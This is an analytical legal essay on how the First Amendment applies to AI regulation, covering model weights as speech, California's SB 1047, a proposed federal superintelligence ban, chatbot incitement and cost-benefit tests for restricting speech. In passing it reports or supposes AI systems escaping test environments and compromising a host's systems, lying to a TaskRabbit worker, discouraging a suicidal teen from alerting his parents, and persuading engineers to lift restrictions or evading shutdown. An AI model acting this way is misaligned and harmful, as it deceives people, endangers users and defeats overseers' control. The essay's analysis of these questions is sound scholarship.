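The comparison with a CD is the weak point in Paradis's case. A CD player reproduces a recording that a musician chose to make. A language model's weights do not reproduce the training texts, except for occasional memorised passages, and their output depends on what each user asks for. Paradis acknowledges that a model abstracts from its sources far more than a CD does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes the difference matter. *Moody* may provide a reason, because users of a social media feed see the platform's selection of posts, while chatbot users do not see the selection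 of texts behind the model. A spam filter is also built from a carefully chosen collection of writing, but it would be odd to call the filter speech about email. Developers now also improve models by rewarding correct answers to programming and mathematics problems, a stage of training that has little to do with compiling anyone's speech.

Even if weights are a machine, a law against sharing them can still target ideas. Suppose Congress made it a crime to share the weights of any model that praises socialism. Nobody can read those weights, but the law would attack ideas and so fail the third *O'Brien* condition. China's rules show that this is a practical possibility. Paradis describes how Chinese officials review new models' training data and answers to make sure they fit the Communist Party's values.

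Rozenshtein allows for such cases. He says restricting weights may violate people's rights if it stops them from using a model, much as a ban on selling a video game would, even if the game's object code is not itself speech. He thinks this argument will seldom help the distributor, since most people use models over the internet and don't need the weights. The point is weaker for a scientist who wants to look inside a model, or for a newspaper that will not send confidential documents to an AI company's computers. Rozenshtein also imagines a person who posts weights to protest AI regulation. The First Amendment would apply, as it did to O'Brien's protest, but the protester would probably lose for the same reason O'Brien did.

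Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about the file itself. Most laws against releasing dangerous models would then face either no First Amendment scrutiny or intermediate scrutiny. The scrutiny would be stricter if a law singled out models by the opinions they express, and perhaps also if it did so by the knowledge their answers contain.

### California's SB 1047

California came close to testing these arguments in 2024. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Salib, Rozenshtein and the law professor Doni Bloomfield defended an early version in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They disagreed about whether the bill was good policy but agreed that the First Amendment case against it was weak.

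Under the version they defended, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of certain extreme capabilities, such as enabling people to make biological weapons that could cause mass casualties. A developer that could not certify this had to take precautions to keep users from using the model in these ways. Developers can no longer enforce those precautions once they have published a model's weights, so the bill would have kept some developers from publishing weights, but only where they could not show that the model was reasonably safe.

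Salib, Rozenshtein and Bloomfield argued that the bill restricted weights because of what they do, not what they express. Under the Supreme Court's usual test for expressive conduct, a person must intend to convey a particular message and an audience must be likely to understand it, and they argued that weights meet neither requirement. To the extent that the bill restricted outputs, they would have applied intermediate scrutiny. They thought preventing mass casualties was obviously an important enough interest to satisfy it, since the Court has accepted much less important ones, such as preserving access to television broadcasts.

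They also said some versions of the bill would be unconstitutional. California could not reject every safety certificate unread, or set a standard that it intended nobody to meet. But the state could require developers to let experts test whether they can get a weapon design from a model before its release, even if no developer yet knew how to pass the test. A company might then have to withhold its model until safety methods improved. They considered this as constitutional as a ban on outdoor fires during a drought, an example much like the one in *Chiles*.

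The comparison with a fire ban works well for a model that breaks into computers. It is less convincing for one that explains how to make a weapon, given how the Supreme Court treated teaching in *Humanitarian Law Project* and counselling in *Chiles*. As a fallback, the three scholars suggested that courts might treat such help as speech that governments may restrict because it is integral to crime or helps terrorists.

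Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings. His objection was about policy, and no court ever considered the constitutional objection to the bill.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Two years later, members of Congress proposed a much stronger measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders announced it in early September 2026 and presented the full bill with Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. His office defended the bill by citing recent failures to control AI systems, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes. In July, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that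 hosts AI models.

According to the sponsors' press release in the Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, artificial superintelligence means an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or one with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. An earlier summary of the bill, as MeriTalk reported it, used a broader definition that included systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

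The bill also covers less capable systems. Del Schlangen, who criticised it in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026, quotes its definition of a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six it lists is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six, and would bar companies from using one internally.

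Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw today's leading models. The sponsors said in their press release that existing models can already hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. The bill covers systems that automate research as well as those that speed it up, so it could apply even if this is not a great acceleration.

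A separate part of the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose systemic risks. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

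People who violate the bill could go to prison for up to twenty years, a penalty the sponsors compare to the one for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which, according to MeriTalk, would force them to dissolve, give up their charters and stop doing business for good. Schlangen notes that the criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, so prosecutors would not have to prove that a developer meant to break the law.

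#### Where the bill restricts conduct

The pause on large training runs is the easiest part to defend, because its threshold is a count of calculations and is unrelated to what a model outputs. This fits Sunstein's view that a flat ban or a pause is content-neutral. A developer relying on Paradis would argue that limiting the size of language models burdens the compiling of speech, but the government could reply that the same limit applies to models trained on any kind of data.

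The ban on superintelligence itself also mostly concerns what a system can do. A system could meet the definition by outperforming people at engineering, strategy and hacking, whatever opinions it expressed. Some precursor traits, such as the ability to break into computers, are even further from speech. A break-in communicates nothing to the victim, and a law against building burglary tools is not a speech law just because the tools are software.

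Other capabilities that worry the sponsors are harder to separate from information. Casar said the bill would halt the capacity to develop biochemical weapons. A model might help develop such weapons by controlling laboratory equipment or by explaining the steps to a person. If prosecutors relied on the model's explanations, the developer would have a much better argument that the law was content-based.

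If Schlangen reads the precursor ban correctly, it would also take away models that many millions of Americans already use to read, write and look things up. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media altogether. The Court assumed that the law was content-neutral but found that it burdened far more speech than the state's purpose required. AI companies would cite *Packingham*, and the government would cite *TikTok*, in which a national security concern about one app led the Court to uphold a law that could shut it down for everyone. The ban on future superintelligence mostly avoids this problem because no one uses such a system yet.

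#### Where it might reach publication and research

The bill's sponsors say it covers building and running systems and does not ban scientific papers. (Secrecy rules for research would raise a different and more serious problem.) But words such as "develop" and "possess" could also cover publishing code. A programmer who posts source code for an efficient training method may have helped to develop a forbidden system that somebody else builds with it. If prosecutors charged the programmer for publishing the code, *Junger* would support a First Amendment defence, and the government would have to justify applying the law in that way even if the rest of the statute regulated only conduct.

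A ban on possessing AI model weights could cover copies that people have already downloaded. Congress can ban those copies as it bans some weapons if weights are machinery, but if they are speech, a ban on keeping them at home could be challenged under *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). In that case, the Supreme Court refused to let a state punish a man for having obscene films in his house.

The phrase "could lead to" makes the bill's scope less certain, because researchers disagree about what would lead to superintelligence. Courts require clearer wording when a criminal law may deter speech. A cautious researcher who could face twenty years in prison for recklessness might keep quiet about work that the bill does not cover. The six listed traits reduce the problem, though "greatly accelerate" still leaves much to a prosecutor's judgment. Casar told an interviewer in November that a narrower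 bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, should be a priority in the next Congress. According to Schlangen, the present bill uses that term once, without defining it.

### Is there a right to do research?

Some AI models are built as experiments rather than commercial products. Safety researchers sometimes train small models to deceive their users or resist being switched off, to study how such behaviour arises and how to remove it. A ban on every system with a dangerous trait would stop this work too, unless Congress made an exception. The researchers would want to argue that the First Amendment protects the experiment as well as the paper that reports it.

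The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to conduct scientific experiments. Governments regulate research on human subjects, dangerous pathogens and radioactive materials without having to satisfy strict scrutiny each time. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), a man who wanted to visit Cuba to learn about conditions there challenged the State Department's refusal to let him go. The Court ruled against him and said that the right to speak and publish does not include an unrestrained right to gather information.

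Other decisions protect some steps that come before publication. Appeals courts have protected people who film the police. In *Western Watersheds Project v. Michael* (2017), the Tenth Circuit considered Wyoming's special penalties for people who crossed private land to collect data about natural resources, such as samples of polluted water. The court held that collecting the data was part of creating speech, so the First Amendment applied.

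The difference may lie in the government's reason for the restriction. Wyoming penalized people because they were gathering information, while a rule about pathogens applies to a scientist because the pathogen may escape. Limits on training dangerous AI systems look more like the pathogen rule if the government fears what the systems will do, and more like Wyoming's law if it mainly wants to keep people from learning how such systems work. A researcher could also complain if the government allowed companies to build a dangerous system for profit but forbade critics to study it.

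### A lawsuit to stop development

Courts, as well as legislatures, could impose a freeze. On 12 November 2026, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other non-profits (the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs want to stop development of advanced systems that spread the means to make biological weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

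A free speech defence is possible even though all the parties are private. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an official sued a newspaper for libel, and the Supreme Court held that a court applying state law in a private lawsuit exercises government power. Character.AI relied on the First Amendment in *Garcia*, which was also a private suit.

Such a defence would depend on what the plaintiffs asked the court to order. An order to halt training runs would be hard to describe as censorship. An order forbidding a company to release weights would revive the dispute between Rozenshtein and Paradis. An order telling companies which subjects their existing chatbots could discuss might be a prior restraint. The companies therefore have reason to describe their work as publishing, and the plaintiffs have reason to describe it as manufacturing.

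## Can the danger of an AI catastrophe satisfy the incitement test?

Incitement is an exception to First Amendment protection that lets the government punish people for what their words may lead others to do. If a chatbot's answer or an argument about AI counted as incitement, officials could punish it without satisfying strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court once let states imprison people for advocating a revolution that had no prospect of happening soon. The Court took fifty years to settle on a rule that the danger must be imminent, and its reasons matter here because an AI catastrophe is still only a forecast.

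### From "clear and present danger" to imminence

During the First World War, Charles Schenck and other Philadelphia socialists mailed 15,000 leaflets against the draft. The leaflets compared conscripts to convicts but, at least in form, recommended only peaceful measures such as a petition for repeal. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld Schenck's conviction. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress may prevent. Despite this wording, the government did not have to show that the leaflets had led anyone to resist the draft.

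Holmes soon had second thoughts. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to Justice Holmes' Dissenting Opinion* credits Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, with persuading him that suppressing speech would hurt the country more than the vague dangers of unpopular doctrines. In *Abrams v. United States*, decided later in 1919, seven justices used Holmes's own phrase to uphold twenty-year sentences for people who distributed leaflets against sending American troops to Russia. Holmes dissented, arguing that Congress could restrict opinions only where there was a "present danger of immediate evil" or an intent to bring it about. He would have protected even opinions "fraught with death", unless the country needed an immediate check on them to save itself.

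In *Gitlow v. New York* (1925), the Supreme Court majority allowed a state to punish revolutionary advocacy before the danger was immediate. Benjamin Gitlow had published a manifesto calling for mass strikes and a communist revolution. The majority reasoned that a "revolutionary spark" may smoulder before it becomes a great fire, and that New York could put it out early. It quoted an Illinois court's warning that if a state had to wait until the danger was certain, its right to protect itself would arise only at the moment of its overthrow, when there would be no prosecutors or courts left to enforce the law. The majority also deferred heavily to the legislature's judgement that such advocacy was dangerous, so Gitlow could not defend himself by showing that his own manifesto was unlikely to have any effect.

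Lawyers call this the "bad tendency" test. Holmes answered in his dissent that "every idea is an incitement", since people act on what they believe unless something outweighs it. He added that Gitlow's long-winded manifesto had no chance of starting an immediate uprising. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), Holmes was rejecting the bad tendency test and calling for "clear and present danger" to be applied more strictly.

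Justice Louis Brandeis gave the fullest explanation of why the danger must be imminent. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Anita Whitney, who had helped found the Communist Labor Party. Brandeis concurred because she had not raised the right objection at trial, but he rejected the majority's reasoning. He thought people could usually defeat a bad idea by arguing against it, and that if there was time to do so, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." He considered a danger imminent only if the harm might come before people could discuss the matter fully. Fear of serious injury was not enough, he wrote, because "men feared witches and burnt women." A legislature could not settle the matter by declaring an emergency, since a defendant could always try to prove that there was none.

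The Court moved unevenly toward Brandeis's position. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), it let the gravity of a feared communist revolution make up for its improbability. It did not adopt a strict rule until *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally on an Ohio farm. He told the gathering that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government kept suppressing white people, and he announced a march on Congress. Ohio sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law much like California's. The Court struck down Ohio's law and overruled *Whitney*. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action. The Court distinguished teaching in the abstract that violence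 is justified from preparing a group to commit it. The test is still the law, and the National Constitution Center calls it one of the most speech-protective legal tests in the world.

### How soon is imminent?

The government must prove intent, imminence and likelihood, and its case fails if it cannot prove all three. Imminence allows very little time, as *Hess v. Indiana* (1973) shows. In May 1970 a sheriff was clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly, with an expletive, that they would take the street "later" or "again". The Indiana courts found that he had meant to stir up the crowd and was likely to succeed. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction because he had not addressed anyone in particular and, at worst, had advocated breaking the law "at some indefinite future time".

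Justice William Rehnquist, writing for three dissenters, thought "later" could have meant more or less immediate action against the police. On that reading, Hess meant minutes or hours. No justice suggested that a state could punish him for something the crowd might do the following year.

A prediction that AI will kill millions of people within five years therefore cannot satisfy the imminence requirement, however well founded it is. But *Brandenburg* requires imminent *lawless action*, and a legislature can change which actions are unlawful. If Congress banned the training of superintelligent systems, a training run due to start tonight would be imminent lawless action, even if the finished system could not hurt anyone for years. The government could then prosecute some speech that is protected now, but only speech intended to incite a specific, imminent violation.

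### A chatbot that urges violence

If a man tells a chatbot that he is parked outside his former employer's house with a loaded gun, and the chatbot tells him to go in and shoot, the crime is imminent. It may well be likely too, if he has come to rely on the chatbot over months of conversation. The difficulty is that incitement also requires somebody to have intended the crime.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley 2023) argues that an AI system has no state of mind and that looking for one is largely fruitless. People who say that a chatbot "lies" are using a word that implies a purpose. Holmes's account of intent in *Abrams* makes intent even harder for a prosecutor to prove. He wrote that a person intends a consequence, strictly speaking, only when it is the aim of the act. On that account, a patriot who argues that the country is building too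 many warplanes does not intend to hinder a war, even if the argument will obviously have that effect. A chatbot that encourages a gunman because its training made an encouraging reply probable has no aim in Holmes's sense.

Someone worried about loss of control might object that newer AI systems pursue goals over many steps, and that those goals are what makes them dangerous. A court could treat such a goal as intent. But it would still need a defendant, because nobody can fine or imprison a model, and it would have to explain why a company should be responsible for a purpose that no one there shared.

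Most of the real cases so far have concerned suicide, which fits the incitement test badly. Noema's *When The AI Says To Kill* describes the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager. According to the court filing, ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign of his plans where his parents might see it and stop him. Jay Edelson, a lawyer who spoke to Noema about such cases, compares the chatbot's conduct to coercion. Suicide is not a crime in American states, so urging it is not urging "lawless action" in the usual sense. Massachusetts courts nevertheless upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, a young woman who had pressed her boyfriend to go through with his suicide, and they required only reckless or wanton conduct. Henderson and colleagues doubt that other courts will extend that case to words alone, especially those from an AI system.

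### Who could supply the intent?

The user is the easiest party to identify as the inciter. If a user has a chatbot write a speech telling a crowd to storm a courthouse and then reads it to the crowd outside, the user has incited a riot, no matter who or what wrote the speech.

Someone who fine-tunes a model, training it further on chosen examples to change its behaviour, could also have the necessary purpose. Henderson and colleagues describe a researcher who fine-tuned a model on hateful posts from the website 4chan and set it to post there automatically. They think liability is more plausible when someone does this for an explicitly harmful purpose and that purpose can be proved. If someone trained a model to find angry people and push them to commit murder that night, a court would have a human intention to consider.

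Intent is harder to find among the people who make an ordinary commercial chatbot. If a company told the workers who rate its model's answers to reward helpfulness and never mentioned crime, the workers might knowingly make the model better at assisting criminals. Henderson and colleagues consider this possible but rare. Even then, a worker who rewards helpful answers doesn't aim at any particular crime.

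An AI company's managers will usually know that, among millions of conversations, a few will go terribly wrong, but that general knowledge is probably not enough to show the intent that incitement requires. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threats, the Supreme Court remarked that this intent is presumably equivalent to purpose or knowledge. On that reading, a company might have the required intent if its staff watched a model urging a specific user towards an attack and let it continue. Henderson and colleagues point out that courts sometimes treat a defendant who deliberately avoids learning the facts as if he knew them. But they also warn that requiring a guilty mind may leave nobody liable. It may even reward carelessness, because a company that studies and corrects its model's worst answers creates evidence that it knew about them.

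In *Counterman*, the justices explained that a strong intent requirement keeps incitement prosecutions from spreading to political dissent. That reason for requiring intent is weaker for a chatbot, which has no political convictions to hide and no fear of prison. But its owner does fear punishment and could respond by making the chatbot refuse to discuss revolution, riots or civil disobedience at all. A court that cares about readers' rights would therefore have reason to keep some requirement of fault, even if it no longer required intent on the chatbot's part.

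### Arguing for superintelligence, or for sabotage

Suppose a researcher publishes an essay urging AI companies to build superintelligence as fast as they can. Many people think that doing so would risk everyone's life, but the essay is not incitement, because building superintelligence is currently legal and so she is not recommending a crime. Her belief that the result will be wonderful doesn't affect this conclusion.

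If Congress passed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the same essay would advocate breaking the law, and her good motives would not help her, because she would want people to do what the statute forbids. The essay would probably still be protected, because it addresses the world at large about a project that takes months and a very large number of chips, which leaves plenty of time for a reply. If she instead ran a laboratory and told engineers who were ready at their keyboards to start a banned training run, she would intend an imminent crime that was likely to happen. Prosecutors would hardly need the incitement test then, since asking an employee to commit a specific crime is ordinary criminal solicitation.

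An activist who fears the same technology may call for sabotage of AI laboratories. Sabotage is already a crime, so intent is easier to prove here than in the other two cases. Imminence and likelihood depend on the setting. He is probably protected if he writes online that someone will have to burn down the data centres before it is too late, much as Brandenburg was when he spoke of "revengeance". But he can go to prison if he stands at the gate of a data centre and shouts at a furious crowd carrying bolt cutters to cut the power now.

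Some cases in between are hard, such as a post that names a laboratory and a date next month. *Hess* suggests that a month is too long to count as imminent. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court protected a civil rights leader who had told a crowd that people who broke a boycott would have their necks broken. The Court noted that the violence in the record came weeks or months after the speech. A post that threatens particular employees could be punishable as a true threat, a separate category that does not require imminence.

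FIRE, a free speech organisation, worries that officials will exploit fear of political violence to criminalise "fiery rhetoric", and it relies on the *Brandenburg* test to prevent that. The test protects enthusiasts for superintelligence and their most radical opponents in the same way. This matters because each side can accuse the other of endangering everyone. If a government could jail researchers for being reckless with human survival, it could also jail activists for obstructing a technology it considered vital to national defence.

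### Dangers that involve no advocacy

In *LLMs and SCOTUS*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that the imminence requirement makes almost all regulation of AI unconstitutional. He reasons that AI output is speech and that even a convinced pessimist must admit that the danger of existing language models is not imminent. He still expects the Supreme Court to side with the government. One reader replied that most proposed rules concern conduct, such as safety testing and data handling. Another thought AI agents were more like human agents than like speech.

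The readers are right about conduct, but Caplan's argument has a further gap, because *Brandenburg* limits the punishment of advocacy. A system that can break into a power station's computers isn't advocating anything, and neither is a model that merely explains how to grow a pathogen. Whether the government may forbid such instructions depends mostly on other rules, including those on helping criminals. Lawsuits over a chatbot's design raise the separate issue of negligence. If a chatbot user shot a man outside the man's house, the victim's family might argue that the company was careless in not making the program end the conversation and display an emergency number. They wouldn't be accusing the company of urging murder. Henderson and colleagues think a claim of negligent design is possible but caution that courts usually require more than negligence when words lead to a death.

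A law that restricts protected speech may fail the incitement test and still pass strict scrutiny or a more lenient test. The government won *Humanitarian Law Project* although nobody showed that the teaching in that case would lead to an imminent attack.

### If there is no time to answer

Under Brandeis's rule, the remedy is more speech "if there be time". A fast loss of control over AI might leave no time. Suppose an AI system spent a weekend improving itself and copying itself to computers around the world, and by Monday nobody could switch it off. Discussion would then be useless, and earlier discussion might also have failed because sceptics could always say that nothing had happened yet. On this view, a court should consider how much time is left to prevent the disaster, which may run out long before anyone is hurt.

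Holmes would have let even the case for proletarian dictatorship prevail if enough people eventually came to believe it. But people can change their minds and overthrow a dictatorship, which they could not do after extinction. Scholars have also questioned the imminence requirement in response to less extreme dangers. Tsesis (2022) considers a simple imminence test inadequate for prosecuting incitement to insurrection, and Healy, in *Brandenburg in a Time of Terror*, treats the terrorist threat after September 2001 as a new challenge to *Brandenburg*.

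But the majority in *Gitlow* accepted this same argument. When the Illinois judges warned of a state with no courts left, they were claiming that the harm would be irreversible and that waiting for proof would mean waiting too long. Anyone who fears an idea enough can make the same claim about it. Justice William O. Douglas, in a separate opinion in *Brandenburg*, reviewed the earlier prosecutions and concluded that the threats had been "often loud but always puny" and that nervous judges had made them seem serious. If a prediction of irreversible disaster were enough to suspend the imminence requirement, the requirement would no longer apply in the cases for which the Court created it.

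That history does not prove that fears about AI are as baseless as the fear of witches, because some AI systems have broken out of test environments. The better answer to the argument is that an essay cannot cause a loss of control by itself. Somebody has to be persuaded by it, raise the money, obtain the chips and run the system, and the government can regulate those later steps without punishing the essay. Opponents also have time to reply before those steps are complete. Brandeis thought that free people should ordinarily prevent crime through education and by punishing those who break the law. The possibility of a sudden catastrophe is therefore a much better reason to restrict running a dangerous system than to restrict arguing for one.

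The case for imminence is stronger when an AI system could use its own words to escape. Henderson and colleagues recount a test in which an AI, with considerable engineering help, got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the AI claimed to have poor eyesight. A more capable system might talk an engineer into lifting a restriction within minutes, before anyone else could argue back. Brandeis's reason for tolerating speech, that there is time to answer it, would not apply to that conversation. Incitement would still be an odd charge, since the engineer might not be breaking any law and no human would have intended the result. The TaskRabbit episode also looks more like fraud than advocacy, because the AI deceived the worker.

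## Can the size of a catastrophe make up for its low probability?

If AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone within thirty years, the harm is neither imminent nor likely enough to satisfy *Brandenburg*. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing eight billion people equals eight million expected deaths, and governments spend heavily to prevent far smaller losses. In 1951 the Supreme Court let the government punish speech on roughly this reasoning, which a well-known judge later expressed as an equation.

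### Learned Hand's formula

In 1948 federal prosecutors charged the leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force. The prosecutors accused them of conspiring to organise a party that would teach and advocate a revolution, not of attempting one. After a nine-month trial a jury convicted them all, and all but one received five years in prison.

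In 1950, Judge Learned Hand wrote the federal appeals court opinion upholding the convictions. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, he asked how long a government that had discovered such a conspiracy must wait before acting. He answered that a court should ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies restricting speech as much as necessary to avoid the danger. Hand had reasoned the same way three years earlier in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He thought a barge owner was negligent if he skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the damage multiplied by its probability.

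In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951), four of the eight justices who took part adopted Hand's formula. Two others upheld the convictions in separate opinions, so the formula lacked a majority even then. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the four, said the government did not have to wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He also refused to make the probability of success the criterion, because he thought the damage from even a doomed uprising made it an evil in itself.

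That refusal made the government's case much easier. A successful communist revolution in the United States was extremely improbable in 1948, but a failed attempt was less so. An official who feared AI could similarly count a system's failed attempt to escape human control as the harm to prevent. That harm would be more probable than extinction, but also much smaller.

No one in *Dennis* put a number on the probability or the gravity of the harm. Vinson inferred the danger from the Communist Party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and "the inflammable nature of world conditions". He conceded that the test was "not a neat, mathematical formulary". The trial judge had decided that the danger was sufficient without asking the jury, and Vinson approved.

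### What is left of it in current law

The Supreme Court has never formally overruled *Dennis*, but it soon stopped using Vinson's formula against political radicals. *Seditious Libel and Incitement to Illegal Action*, a chapter in an open legal casebook, describes how the justices turned against Smith Act prosecutions. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), they required prosecutors to prove advocacy of specific illegal conduct and did not mention the formula. Under *Brandenburg*, the gravity of a danger no longer makes up for its improbability when the government punishes advocacy.

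Hand's sentence has occasionally reappeared. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court used it to frame its review of a trial judge's order forbidding newspapers to report certain evidence before a murder trial. The Court struck the order down, partly because the judge had not established that milder measures, such as moving the trial, would fail. The First Amendment Encyclopedia treats *Brandenburg* as having replaced Hand's formula in cases about criminal punishment of speech.

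Government lawyers proposed a broader kind of weighing in *United States v. Stevens* (2010), a case about videos of animal cruelty. They wanted courts to compare the value of a whole category of speech with its harm to society when deciding whether that category is protected. The Supreme Court called that idea "startling and dangerous" and instead looked for a historical tradition of leaving the category unprotected. Feldman (2017) argues, however, that the Court largely invented the division between protected and unprotected categories after 1937 while suggesting that it was much older. Even if he is right, the government today has little hope of persuading a court that writing about AI loses its protection because the expected harm is enormous.

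Courts still weigh harms in other ways, for example when they ask whether the government's interest is compelling. *Free Speech Consequentialism*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that judges may do this, but should do it sparingly and count only harms that resemble those caused by conduct. That limit would exclude mere offence but not deaths in an engineered pandemic, however improbable, so it doesn't solve the problem of tiny probabilities.

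### Posner's equation

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and the best-known advocate of applying economics to law, published *Free Speech in an Economic Perspective* in 1986. He proposed that courts should uphold a restriction on speech if

V + E < P × L / (1 + i)^n

Hammer (1988), in *Free Speech and the "Acid Bath"*, explains the symbols:

- V is the value of the information that society loses when the government suppresses the speech.
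- E is the cost of legal errors, such as suppressing speech that the law was not meant to cover.
- P is the probability that the speech will cause the harm.
- L is the size of the harm.
- i is the discount rate, which reflects how much less people care about a later loss than an immediate one.
- n is the number of periods, here years, between the speech and the harm.

Hand's version is B < P × L, where B is the whole cost of the restriction. Posner split that cost into two parts and added a discount for time. Time also affects P, because people have longer to argue against an idea or take other precautions when the harm is distant. If the discount rate i is zero, a harm a century away counts as much as one tomorrow, which is almost the opposite of *Brandenburg*'s requirement that the lawless action be imminent.

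The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Congress banned publication in a whole field of AI research because publication would create a 0.1% chance of human extinction thirty years from now. If a life is valued at $10 million, close to the figure American agencies use when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, eight billion lives give an L of $80 quadrillion. Multiplying by P gives $80 trillion. Discounting that at 3% a year for thirty years divides it by about 2.4, so the right side comes to roughly $33 trillion.

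That is about what the American economy produces in a year. Unless the lost research and the errors of enforcement would cost more than that, the formula favours the ban. (This assumes that the ban would remove the risk entirely. If foreign laboratories would publish half of the same work anyway, the benefit might be only half as large.)

Suppose one newspaper essay against a bill to regulate AI makes the bill slightly less likely to pass, and so raises the risk of extinction by one in a billion. The essay's expected cost, without discounting, is $80 million.

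| Added risk of extinction | Expected cost, undiscounted | Expected cost, discounted at 3% for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $80 trillion | $33 trillion |
| One in a million | $80 billion | $33 billion |
| One in a billion | $80 million | $33 million |
| One in a trillion | $80,000 | $33,000 |

Hardly any newspaper essay is worth $80 million to its readers, so the government could suppress this one unless the costs of legal error were very large. It could suppress most other criticism of AI regulation on the same ground. An administration that saw AI as the country's best defence against pandemics or foreign enemies could use the same calculation to suppress essays *supporting* the bill. Nobody can measure a change in risk of one in a billion, so the outcome would depend on which officials made the estimate.

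A higher discount rate or a longer delay does not solve this. At 3% a year, it takes about 234 years for discounting to reduce a harm's present value a thousandfold, but most warnings about AI concern the next few decades. Many people would also deny that a death in thirty years matters less than a death today.

The formula also perversely gives persuasive speech less protection. Posner would assign a higher P to speech that is emotive, that appeals to the audience's self-interest, or whose speaker intends the result, so a persuasive essay against AI regulation would be easier to censor than a dull one. Hammer objects that this approach comes close to protecting speech only when it is ineffective, and gives the great civil rights speeches of the 1950s and 1960s as examples of speech that would receive a high P.

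Hammer also objects that strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means, whereas Posner's inequality allows any restriction that costs less than the harm. This objection becomes more serious as L grows. If $33 trillion is at stake, a ban on one dangerous technique and a ban on the entire field both pass. *Free speech by the numbers* (Price, 2009) describes a later version of Posner's test, under which a government should keep tightening a rule only while each extra step prevents more harm than it costs. This would rule out pointless restrictions, but a step that removed one more billionth of the risk would still be worth up to $80 million, so the government could keep tightening for a very long time.

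### Did Posner mean it literally?

In *Pragmatism versus purposivism in First Amendment analysis* (2002), Posner wrote that courts can rarely quantify the consequences of speech and that the costs are not mainly monetary. He preferred to call his approach "pragmatic" because talk of costs and benefits exaggerates the available precision. He also thought judges should weigh consequences outside the settled core of the law, and that the balance struck for a whole class of cases can become a rule that later judges simply apply. On that view, a pragmatic judge could treat the protection of newspaper essays as settled, without calculating the risk of each one.

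Price quotes Posner as saying that free speech is beneficial enough that the government should have to prove great cost before restricting it. But Posner, who was generally skeptical of regulating the marketplace of ideas, made an exception for speech that creates "calamitous dangers". An AI catastrophe would be such a danger if the warnings are right.

Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) covers asteroid strikes, engineered diseases and other threats to human survival. In its chapter *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he suggested that lawyers may be making catastrophe more likely by exaggerating how much strong measures against terrorism would harm civil liberties. The Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*, a hostile review, quotes his view that civil liberties are "the point of balance between security and liberty, with neither entitled to priority". The review objects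 that he would curtail liberties while admitting that nobody knows how likely a catastrophic attack is. Slate's *Risky Business* objects that Posner wanted the government to balance liberties against the risk of biological terrorism but gave no practical example of the calculation. That example would have been the most useful one for AI, because it would have had to assign a value to liberty and a probability to an attack that had never happened.

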